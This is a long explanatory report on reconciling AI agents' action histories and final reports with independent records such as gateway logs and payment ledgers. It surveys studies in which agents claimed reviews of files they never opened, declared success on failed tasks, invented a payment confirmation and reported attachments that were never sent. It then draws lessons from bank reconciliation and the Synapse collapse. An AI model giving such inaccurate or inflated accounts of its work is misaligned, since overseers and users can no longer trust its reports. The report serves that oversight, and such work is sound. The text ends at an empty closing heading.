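# Reconciling AI agents' own action histories with outside records

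## The records an agent's action leaves and who writes each

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending an email, changing a file or moving money. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes monitoring data formats, gives the example of completing a financial transaction on a user's behalf. People seldom watch each step an agent takes, so anyone who later wants to know what it did has to rely on records.

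An agent's action leaves records on the agent's own side, in the programs the action passes through and at the organisation it reaches. Reconciliation means comparing records that different parties or programs kept independently, entry by entry, and explaining every difference, as bookkeepers do with a firm's cash book and its bank statement. For an agent, one side of the comparison is its action history, which is everything that the model and its surrounding software recorded. The other side is an outside record, meaning any record of the agent's actions that neither of them writes. A dashboard that displays the agent's own log in a tidier layout is not independent of that log, so it gives an investigator nothing new to compare.

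### How a request leaves the agent

A language model only outputs text. To act, it outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a refund function and an amount. The agent framework, the software around the model, reads the tool call, runs the function and returns the result to the model, so the model issuing a refund has no direct connection to the payment system. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the same sequence, in which the application intercepts the tool call and routes it to the right server for execution.

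According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these calls, in 2024. Under MCP, a client inside the application sends requests to an MCP server, a program that offers tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a request carries an identifying number, the tool's name and the arguments. The reply carries the same number, the result and, if the tool failed, an error flag.

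Many companies put another program between the agent and the server to control or monitor traffic. A proxy forwards requests for the programs that send them. A gateway receives requests as if it were the server behind it, and the requesting program may have no indication that the gateway is there, according to an old web definition in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia. Either program can keep a log, which is a file or database that records each event, usually with its time. Makers of agent products use the words "proxy" and "gateway" loosely, so "gateway log" here means a log kept by either one.

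### One refund in five records

In this example, a shop sells kitchenware online and has an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that a $40 teapot arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, calls a refund tool and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The shop is the operator, the business that runs the agent. It also runs a gateway and a refund server, and the gateway sits between the agent framework and the refund server. The refund server is a small MCP server that holds the credentials for the shop's account at a payment processor. The processor is the counterparty, the organisation whose systems the agent acts on.

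*The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a tianpan.co blog post on a similar case, separates what the user asked for, what the agent decided and what the tool executed. When money is involved, the last part needs to be divided further into the request, the reply and the effect, meaning the change the counterparty's system actually made, because these three may not match.

| Record | Who writes it | When | Intention | Request | Reply | Effect |
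|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Agent framework | At each tool call and each result | Only as text from the model | Yes, though often without the amount | As it reached the framework | No |
| Operating-system events | The operating system or a monitoring program | As programs start, files change and connections open | No | That a connection opened, seldom its content | That data came back | Only on the shop's own machine |
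| Gateway log | Gateway or proxy | As calls and replies pass through | No | Yes, in whatever detail the operator configured | As it passed the gateway | No |
| Ledger | Payment processor | On accepting the request, and at each later change | A short reason code at most | Only if it arrived | No, though it holds the refund behind the reply | Yes, in the processor's own accounts |
| Final report | The model | After the last tool call | In the model's words | In the model's words | In the model's words | As a claim |

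The framework opens the trace first, starting an entry when the model outputs the call and completing it when a result arrives. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends including the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call, and requires an error type if the operation failed. Recording the arguments and the result is optional because both may contain sensitive information. A shop that kept the default settings would therefore have a trace showing that the refund tool ran on Tuesday morning and finished without an error, but not that the refund was for $40. To reconcile amounts, the shop would have to turn on the field that records them beforehand.

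An agent's intention is harder to recover than the amount it refunded. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, point out that two runs of an agent can produce identical tool calls for different reasons, and that a reason the model states may be a rationalisation after the fact. The refund agent would make the same call whether it took the $40 from the order or from the customer's message. A trace can store the model's explanation, but the model wrote that explanation, and no outside record can confirm it.

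Below the framework, the operating system handles every program start, file change and network connection, and a monitoring program can log them. Vispute and Kadam describe a setup with two such monitors. One logs each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) before it runs, with its arguments and time. The other logs each file that appears, changes or disappears in the agent's working directories. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. In the teapot example, a log of network events would show the refund server connecting to the processor's address and exchanging some data, but encryption would hide the amount. Such logs are useful when activity bypasses the tools, for instance if the agent wrote and ran a script that contacted the processor directly.

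The gateway writes its entry as the call passes. In a sample line from agentgateway's *MCP observability*, the MCP fields give the method, the target server, the tool's name and identifiers for the session and the trace. Operators of Envoy AI Gateway can add the request's own number. None of these fields records an amount of money. The July version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes the amount easier to miss, because it puts the method and tool name in headers, the labelled lines ahead of a web request's body, so that a gateway can route and authorise calls without opening the body. A gateway that reads only the headers can log a call to the refund tool without recording the size of the refund. The same version lets a server's developer prevent this by marking a parameter to be copied into its own header. An amount in whole cents qualifies because the rule allows integers.

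Even a detailed entry in this gateway log covers a call only as far as the refund server, so "success" means that the refund server returned a successful reply. The log does not include the refund server's own request to the processor or any call that bypasses the gateway.

The processor's ledger is the record closest to the action's effect. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists what one large payment processor stores for each refund: an identifier, the amount in the currency's smallest unit (4000 for $40), the original charge, the creation time and a status. The refund also links to a balance transaction, which, according to Stripe's *Balance transactions*, the company creates for every transaction that enters or leaves an account's balance. The shop can give "duplicate", "fraudulent" or "requested by customer" as the reason, so the refund for the cracked teapot falls under the third, with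 no mention of the damage. The shop can also attach notes, such as an order number, which the processor stores but which remain the shop's claims.

The ledger records a refund before the money reaches the customer's account. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the customer sees the credit about five to ten business days later. If the shop's balance is too low, a card refund waits as "pending". If the customer's bank can't process the refund, it sends the money back, which can take up to 30 days, and the status then changes to "failed". The trace still holds the reply from Tuesday morning. Gateway logs may be deleted before a refund fails. The gateway documented in Agentic Community's *Audit logging* deletes its audit entries after seven days by default, so if the refund fails in its third week, the matching entry is gone unless the operator chose a longer period.

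The final report is the message in which the model tells the user what it did, such as "I've refunded $40 to your card." It is the only one of the five records that can cover everything from intention to effect, and it is the least constrained. The model writes it from the text in its input, which normally includes the tool's result. But the model could write the same sentence if the tool had returned an error or had never run, and agents do misreport in this way.

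### Text from the model, entries from software

A trace is far better evidence of what an agent sent than the agent's final report. The model writes the report, while ordinary program code adds an entry to the trace whenever it runs a tool, regardless of what the model writes afterward. For example, a model might enter 40 in the amount field of a refund tool that expects cents, then report a $40 refund when the customer got 40 cents. If the operator has turned on the recording of arguments, the trace will contain the 40 and reveal the mistake.

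The trace can be less accurate than the model's report about what happened at the processor. Suppose the processor refunds the right amount, but its reply gets lost. After thirty seconds the framework stops waiting and writes an error into the trace. The model overlooks the error and tells the customer that the refund went through. The report contradicts the trace and is correct, but only by luck, since nothing in the model's input supported it.

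The wording of that error entry matters because the shop can conclude from a refusal by the processor that no money moved, but after thirty seconds of silence it cannot tell from its own side whether the refund took effect. Model Context Protocol (2026) treats a timeout inside the client's own software as a local error, and tells developers to ensure that nobody can mistake it for an error from the other side.

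Lost replies are accidents, but Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes more serious threats to the trace. If an attacker has taken over the agent, or its code is faulty, the misbehaving code may also write the trace. An operator with something to hide can also rewrite the trace before anyone else reads it. Figuera raises the same objection to proxies in the operator's infrastructure. The gateway log and the operating-system events are therefore "outside records" only in a limited sense, because they lie outside the agent's software but the shop keeps both. Only the ledger comes from another organisation. A gateway log beyond the agent's reach is independent enough for a shop checking its own agent, but a customer in a dispute with the shop has much less reason to accept it.

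Two cryptographic techniques make later changes to a record detectable. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data yields a different value, so checking the data against a safely stored hash reveals tampering. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check with a matching public key. It shows that the key's holder signed the record and that the content has not changed since. Neither technique ensures that an entry is true. If the framework writes "timeout" and signs it, the record is authentic even though the customer still has the $40. A signature from the processor would be stronger evidence, and Figuera proposes that services sign receipts for the calls they receive.

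### Three comparisons

Comparing the final report with the ledger would show whether the customer got $40, but if the figures differed, it would not show where the fault was. Three shorter comparisons, each testing something different, do show this.

Comparing the report with the trace tests whether the model described its own calls honestly and accurately. Both records are on the agent's side, so the operator can run the check immediately, without anyone else's cooperation. The main work is turning the report's free text into claims that can be matched to trace entries. For example, "I've refunded $40" becomes one call to the refund tool with an amount of 4000 cents and a successful result. Even perfect agreement between the two records doesn't show whether the processor issued the refund.

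Comparing the trace with the gateway log, in both directions, tests whether the framework recorded the calls that actually went out. Vispute and Kadam's program looks for a step in the agent's own file behind every call in the independent logs, and for a logged call behind every step, then compares tool names and inputs. An entry with no acceptable match is an exception, which Vispute and Kadam read as a sign of a hidden or fabricated action. In this report, an unreported action is one that appears in an outside record but not in the action history, and a fabricated action is one that the agent's side claims but that never took place. Exceptions can also have other causes, because a framework that stores only a sample of its traces will leave entries unmatched, as will a brief gateway outage.

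Comparing the gateway log with the effects recorded at the counterparty tests whether requests changed anything there. For the teapot, the gateway's entry should match one refund of 4000 cents against the right charge. If the ledger has no such refund, the request may have failed beyond the gateway, or the processor may have refused it. A refund in the ledger without a gateway entry may not have come from the agent, since the shop's staff can also issue refunds by hand from Stripe's dashboard. This comparison takes the longest because a refund's status can change for weeks. It is also the only one of the three that uses a record the shop did not write.

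In the 40-cent case, the amount is the same in the ledger and, if they record it, in the trace and the gateway log. Only the final report differs, so the error is the model's. In the lost-reply case, a successful reply in the gateway log means that the reply was lost between the gateway and the framework. If the log contains only the request, the shop has to ask the processor.

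## How often agents' own accounts differ from what they did

In the 40-cent refund, the final report was the only incorrect record. In 2026, several research groups counted such mismatches in test tasks and real work, and found rates from 3% to 96%. The rates vary partly because of the models and tasks, but also because of what each group checked the reports against and which runs it included in the total.

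An agent's report can differ from the facts in several ways. An omission leaves out something the reader needed to know, such as a failed refund attempt. An overstatement exaggerates work that did happen, such as saying the money has arrived when the agent has only submitted the refund. A fabrication describes an action that never took place, such as a refund when the agent never called the refund tool. An honest error is a false statement that the model had grounds for, perhaps because the refund server returned "success" for a refund that the processor had refused. An investigator can find the first three by comparing the report with a good enough record of the action. To recognise an honest error, the investigator also has to know what was in the model's input when it wrote the report. These studies don't establish whether the model meant to mislead.

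### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared reports with traces under controlled conditions. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that includes how the agent scoped its review. There are five such tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
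- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 documents)

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model attempted each task twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. Every folder is small enough for each proprietary model to take in at once, so those models could have read everything.

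A program that uses no language model determines which files the agent "touched". For each file, it lists the lines that appear in no other file of the task. If any of those lines appears in a tool result, the file counts as touched, whether the agent opened it, searched it or left it to a subagent (a helper agent that it started). Seeing the file's name in a directory listing is not enough. The rule is lenient because an agent whose search returns one such line from a long file gets credit for the whole file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

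Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The brief was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs: the agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim of a full review | Incomplete runs: gap unmentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
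| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
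| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

A check for false statements alone would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the twelve, although its briefs did not mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete runs. OverclaimBench can therefore separate omission from false claims, but it distinguishes overstatement from fabrication less clearly. For example, an agent that has touched 200 files and writes "I reviewed all 240 files" overstates the review as a whole and fabricates the reading of 40 files.

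To find out whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each folder. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their readers. These figures pool tasks whose defects differ in difficulty, so overclaiming alone does not explain the ratio of 1.8. The link between reading and finding defects is much clearer, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% otherwise.

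Some of the misses look like honest errors. In the proof task, agents that had read a flawed step sometimes restated it without the flaw, certified the proof and said they had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the version in the file. The trace records which text reached the model but not how carefully the model examined it, so an operator can use it to test an agent's claim to have read the file, but not its claim to have checked the proof.

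Delegation further complicates honest error, because the main agent may be repeating what a subagent told it. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading briefs also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. But the number of misleading briefs fell from about 276 to 183 in 600 runs, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

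The headline rates come from demanding reviews and should not be generalized to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made the folders large and complex partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Long sessions and short reports

Real sessions show what reports leave out when nobody has designed the task to provoke a mistake. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection from developers who agreed to have their sessions logged. For the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log of tool calls, they calculated:

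omission = 1 − (logged actions that at least one claim in the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

The average omission was 0.906, so a typical report referred to roughly one action in eleven. Much of this results from how the method counts. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. Four claims can therefore cover at most four of 59 actions, which gives an omission of at least 0.93. A sentence such as "I updated all twelve pages" would count as one action. The formula also gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one. If the refund agent looks up the order, issues the refund and reports only the refund, its omission is 0.5, though the report leaves out nothing the customer needs. The 0.906 therefore measures how much reports compress the work, and only some of what they leave out matters to a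 reader.

In a second test, a language model saw only the agent's final report and listed which of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, the report implied. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored each list against the log on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and surplus actions. The average was 0.202, even though the lists didn't have to name particular files or commands, so an operator can't rebuild a lost trace from final reports.

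The same researchers tested whether reports lean toward the plans agents had announced beforehand. They measured how well the sequence of actions in each report fits the plan, and subtracted how well it fits the log. This difference rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Part of the rise follows from the definitions. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so the difference cannot be above zero. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that agents report planned steps they never took, such as running tests, though they may well do so.

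Some sessions contain reports of actions that the logs don't show. In one, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log held only text searches of the test files and no command that ran them. In another, the agent said it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a status check. In a third, the agent announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), though it had only inspected an automated build and read some files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hesitate to call these fabrications, since the agent may have believed that it had reached the state it described. That explanation is more plausible for the claim about passing tests than for the pull request, which no call created. Operating-system events could independently show whether a test program had started.

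### Why the study gives no rate of false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted false claims across the whole collection by matching 20,641 claims to the logs. They settled 45.2% of the verdicts with simple rules, mostly where a claim named a file or a command. For most of the rest, they gave the claim and the candidate actions to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked whether the log supported the claim.

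Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, with the verdicts hidden from the human coder. The model had accepted 66 of the claims and the coder accepted 36. In 37 cases only the model accepted the claim, and in seven only the coder did. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.185. The pipeline had classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but after this check the researchers drew no conclusion from that figure. They regard it as a lower bound because the errors mostly favoured the agent. The coder's results can't be used to estimate the rate for all claims, because the sample was stratified by the model's verdicts.

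An operator who uses a language model to match reports to traces could get the same leniency and miss exceptions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports from the same collection by hand. One author labelled the claims in 435 reports and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records support, so some of these claims may be true. Yang and colleagues do not extend the figure from their sample to the whole collection.

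They also sorted a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after pushing its changes to a different repository from the one the pull request used. Another reported that production was healthy after a fix, based on a health check that referred to an older version. The claims closest to fabrication, which misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed, made up only 3.8%. Some claims were honest mistakes. For example, an agent with six open tasks added four and reported fourteen.

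Users may notice some kinds of false claim more readily than others, so the proportions could differ among claims that nobody challenged. If they hold even roughly, an operator who only checks that each claimed call appears in the trace will miss most false claims, because the calls usually did take place. The operator would also have to compare each call's target, version and result with the report.

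A better model with better instructions can do much of this work. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and checks each one against the records, guided by their categories of error. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The leniency that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found is therefore not a fixed property of language models, though an operator would need a hand-checked sample to know how lenient its own checker is. The detector can also be too strict. In one case, an installation that normally creates a certain file had succeeded, but the detector rejected the claim that the file had been created because nobody had looked for it afterward.

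### Claims of success against the final state

A trace records what the agent attempted. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tests whether the attempt worked by comparing agents' claims with the final state of the systems they acted on. It uses two existing benchmarks in which a program checks that state after each run. A run is a "false success" if the agent signals that it has finished the task but the check shows that it has not.

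On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish. Some agent designs always write "success", so Advani kept the two that sometimes write "fail". Using older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, these agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status, ranging from 67% to 89% by model. Advani also studied newer models on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. He searched the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed" and classed 35.6% of the runs as false successes, ranging from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, the share was only 3%. This figure comes from a single domain with 15 cases, so the customer's ability to check may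 not be the reason.

These percentages are all shares of failed runs. A team using agents would rather know how often a claim of success is false, which can be roughly estimated from Advani's counts. On tau2-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded and 616 were false successes. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. On AppWorld, the two agent designs wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times, or about 71%. The two benchmarks differ much less in the share of failed runs that were reported as successes.

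Checking the end state is the strongest test of whether a task succeeded, but it gives the least information about what went wrong. On tau2-bench, an agent fails if it never issues a required refund, refunds the wrong item, or issues the right refund twice. Any of these failures counts as a false success if the agent closes with a confident message. The check therefore groups fabrication, overstatement and honest error together, and it ignores omissions from the agent's account unless they hide a failure.

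Advani also tested whether language models could spot false successes by reading the record of a run. His score was the chance that a judge would rate a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across five judge models and several sets of instructions, the best result on tau2-bench was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to accept confident language in the closing message. Three of them rated runs with such language as considerably more complete than runs that admitted failure, whatever the outcome. AppWorld agents write no closing message, and there the judges treated long sequences of calls as a sign of success. Their best score at separating false successes from admitted failures was 0.54. These judges, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than the model behind Yang and colleagues' detector.

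With a tenth of tau2-bench runs flagged for human review, a small statistical classifier found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its accuracy dropped when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks. Neither the classifier nor the judges saw the final state of the database. A shop that can query the payment processor's ledger can check whether a refund exists instead of inferring it from the agent's wording.

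### A claimed payment and its calendar entries

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent's false claim can spread into other records. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea ran three agents on twelve office and customer-service tasks. In a flight booking, an agent clicked the "Pay" button and said it could see a payment confirmation. The tool had returned no such message, and the browser still showed the payment form. After another click, the agent claimed to see the reservation details, again without looking at the page. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number and flight times, and told the user the booking was complete.

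The calendar events were real entries in an outside record, but they only repeat the agent's claim about the booking. An investigator who found them might mistake them for confirmation. A record supports a claim about a booking only if the booking itself produced the record, which here would be the airline's or travel site's own entry.

The trace can sometimes rule out an honest error as well. In another task, an agent wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but its email call contained no attachment. Two steps earlier, the agent had noted that it would be unable to attach the file, so its own input contradicted the claim. The judging model noticed the mismatch, and Baek and colleagues found that it generally caught such cases. They gave it narrow yes-or-no questions for each task, which may explain why it did better than judges that had to decide whether a whole task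 had succeeded. The institutes reviewed these cases qualitatively and did not report a rate.

### What developers object to and what AI companies measure

The largest study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. It found 16,118 supported episodes, 22.58% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting, mostly premature claims of success. That figure is a share of developers' objections, not of all sessions or agent reports. The study also misses false reports that developers believed or corrected without comment.

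Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of objections between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of user messages, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. When Tang and colleagues calculated the trend separately for sessions in code editors and on the command line, the rise was not statistically significant in either. The study design also can't reliably distinguish honest error from fabrication, because the cause could not be determined from the conversation in 48% of the self-reporting episodes.

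AI companies have more data on their own models and publish some test results in system cards, which are released with the models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which predates GPT-6 Astra, lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding traffic. Each company audited its own models using its own definitions, so the results are not directly comparable with each other or with OverclaimBench.

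In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed actions it had never taken. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders in training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench and did not mention the gap in another 45%. All of those reviews were possible to finish, so a model that has learned to admit when a task is impossible may still not admit that it stopped early.

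## What carries over from bank and payments reconciliation

Because agents often misreport their work, an operator needs a routine for comparing their records with outside ones. Bookkeepers have long had such a routine for money. Many businesses compare their cash records with the bank's statement once a month, and firms that handle large numbers of card payments often do it daily. Most of the steps also work for agents' actions, but some rely on properties of financial transactions that other actions lack.

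### Two balances that must agree

A business records a cheque when writing it, and the bank records it when paying out the money. The two balances therefore differ on most days, even if nobody has made a mistake. In a bank reconciliation, the bookkeeper adjusts each balance for whatever it doesn't yet include and checks that the results are equal.

In a worked example from VCC, a college in Vancouver, a bakery's bank statement shows $7,224.28 at the end of January, while its books show $7,510.74.

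| Bank's side | Amount | Bakery's side | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on the statement | $7,224.28 | Balance in the books | $7,510.74 |
| Deposits in transit | + $1,884.52 | Interest | + $28.96 |
| Outstanding cheques | − $1,805.10 | Service charges | − $4.00 |
| | | Fee for new cheques | − $32.00 |
| | | Customer's bounced cheque | − $200.00 |
| Adjusted balance | $7,303.70 | Adjusted balance | $7,303.70 |

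AccountingCoach's *Company’s Process for Preparing its Bank Reconciliation* gives this rule for placing each adjustment: "Put the item where it isn't." The bakery has recorded the deposits in transit and the outstanding cheques, but the bank hasn't yet processed the deposits or paid the cheques, so both go on the bank's side. The items on the bakery's side are already on the bank statement but not in the books.

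Only the adjustments on the bakery's side require new entries in its books. The textbook chapter *Bank Reconciliation*, for example, records an $80 bank fee as an expense and reduces cash by the same amount. The differences on the bank's side should disappear once the bank processes the deposits and pays the cheques. If a January cheque is still outstanding in June, the bookkeeper has to find out why.

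An error is corrected in whichever record has the wrong amount. In another textbook chapter, *Define the Purpose of a Bank Reconciliation, and Prepare a Bank Reconciliation*, a plumbing company enters a $2,000 cheque in its books as $1,760. The bank deducted the right amount, so the bookkeeper has to lower the book balance by $240.

The final comparison can reveal items that nobody has noticed. If the bakery had overlooked the bounced cheque, its adjusted balance would have been $7,503.70, and the $200 gap would have revealed a missing item and its amount. A figure used this way is called a control total. It can't catch every mistake, since paying the right amount to the wrong supplier leaves the cash balance correct.

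### Three records of the same sales

A business that accepts cards receives its money through a payment processor, which adds a third record. The processor usually collects a day's transactions into a batch, subtracts refunds and its fees, and pays the remainder into the business's bank account as one sum.

Suppose the kitchenware shop's ledger for Monday lists 51 sales worth $2,030 and two refunds worth $65. The processor's report lists 50 sales worth $2,000, the same two refunds and $60 in fees. On Wednesday, the bank account receives a single deposit of $1,875.

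The shop first compares its ledger with the processor's report, line by line, and finds one unmatched sale of $30. The customer paid at 11:50 p.m., after the processor's day had ended. The shop and the processor used different cut-offs, the times that determine which period a transaction belongs to. If the sale appears in Tuesday's batch, it was a timing difference, a mismatch that disappears once the slower record includes the transaction.

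The shop then compares the processor's report with the bank deposit. Sales of $2,000 minus $65 in refunds and $60 in fees leave $1,875, the amount deposited, so the money has arrived in full. The shop could not tell from the deposit alone whether a refund went to the right customer. If it had compared its ledger directly with the deposit, it would have found a $90 gap without being able to tell that $30 was a late sale and $60 was fees.

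Firms with thousands of transactions often set a tolerance, a difference small enough to accept without investigation. Rounding in currency conversion, for example, can leave two records a cent apart. Many small errors in the same direction can add up to a lot of money, so the firm should keep a running total of the differences it has accepted.

Suppose instead that the deposit is $12 too high and nobody knows why. The shop can put the $12 in a suspense account, a temporary account for amounts it can't yet classify. The books then balance, which makes the problem easy to forget, so accountants sort open items by age. A sale missing from the processor's report for one day is probably a timing difference, but one still missing after a month probably has another cause.

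AccountingCoach recommends that the person preparing a bank reconciliation should not write cheques, record receipts or make entries in the cash account. Otherwise, an employee who wrote a cheque to themselves could also explain away the difference it caused. In a small business, the owner should prepare the reconciliation instead of the bookkeeper. A second person usually reviews and signs the reconciliation, including the list of items still open.

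### Synapse and the missing millions

The collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies in 2024 shows how much harm an unresolved exception can do. Synapse, a US software company, connected about 100 financial apps with the banks that held their customers' money, mostly in pooled accounts. A bank could see a pooled account's total but relied on Synapse's ledger for each customer's share. Some customers' deposits went into one bank while their withdrawals came out of another. McWilliams (2024), the trustee who took over the bankrupt company, wrote in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* that this made reconciliation both essential and difficult.

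People had compared these records before the collapse. Synapse sent daily ledger reports to Evolve, one of its four partner banks, and in 2023 Synapse's audit committee hired the consulting firm Kroll to audit and reconcile the ledgers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later sued Synapse for failing to keep adequate records and ensure that they matched the banks'. The CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) alleges that by September 2023 Synapse and Evolve both knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Each blamed the other, and they had not resolved the dispute when Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024.

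In May 2024, Synapse stopped sending the daily reports, and Evolve lost access to the dashboard that showed customers' balances. Evolve and another bank, Lineage, froze the accounts, so customers could not withdraw money or pay bills. Synapse then ran out of money and laid off its remaining employees. Evolve said the ledger was hard to interpret without people who knew the system, and McWilliams could not afford to hire them or a forensic accounting firm. The banks had to reconcile their records with each other.

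In her first report, on June 6, McWilliams put the shortfall at $85 million. The ledger showed that customers were still owed about $265 million, while the banks held about $180 million. A week later, her *Chapter 11 Trustee's Second Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024) gave a range of $65 million to $96 million, because it was unclear whether about $31 million in interest and rebate payments belonged to customers. The CFPB says she estimated $60 million to $90 million, but her own estimate in January 2025 was still $65 million to $95 million.

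The control total showed that a large sum was missing, but not where it had gone. One bank, AMG, reported that its pooled funds matched Synapse's ledger to the dollar, except for two apps whose operators had not confirmed their small balances. American Bank said the other banks owed it about $2.3 million for May card transactions that had never settled. Ordinarily these would have been timing differences that cleared by themselves, but with Synapse gone they could not.

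Even the accounts that the banks considered finished needed more work. In June 2024, the banks believed they had fully reconciled the demand deposit accounts, a much smaller group separate from the pooled funds in dispute. Evolve had reported holding about $6.3 million in these accounts. By January 2025, Evolve had paid out $7.4 million and found at least another $2.5 million to distribute (McWilliams, 2025, *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fourteenth Status Report*).

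AMG urged the banks to trace cash flows from the last date when Evolve's cash agreed with Synapse's ledger. AMG had an interest in the outcome, since it believed the main problem lay at Evolve, but its suggestion follows normal bookkeeping practice. Starting from balances both sides accept limits the search to later transfers. Without such a date, the banks might have to work through years of transfers.

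By January 2025, the banks had returned over $192 million of the $219 million they had reported holding in May 2024. The returned money includes what AMG had paid out before McWilliams's first report. She had still not established the exact size or source of the shortfall, though it appeared to predate the bankruptcy. In April, McWilliams (2025) announced in *Chapter 11 Trustee’s Sixteenth Status Report* that she had stopped the reconciliation work for lack of money. In her later motion to end the case, quoted in Chapter11Cases' *Synapse Financial Trustee Seeks to End Chapter 11 Case*, she also blamed some banks' refusal to supply data voluntarily.

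The court dismissed the case in November 2025 with many customers still waiting for their money, as Banking Dive reported. Later that month, the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* set aside $46.2 million for Synapse's victims, less than the lowest estimate of the shortfall.

### A procedure for agent actions

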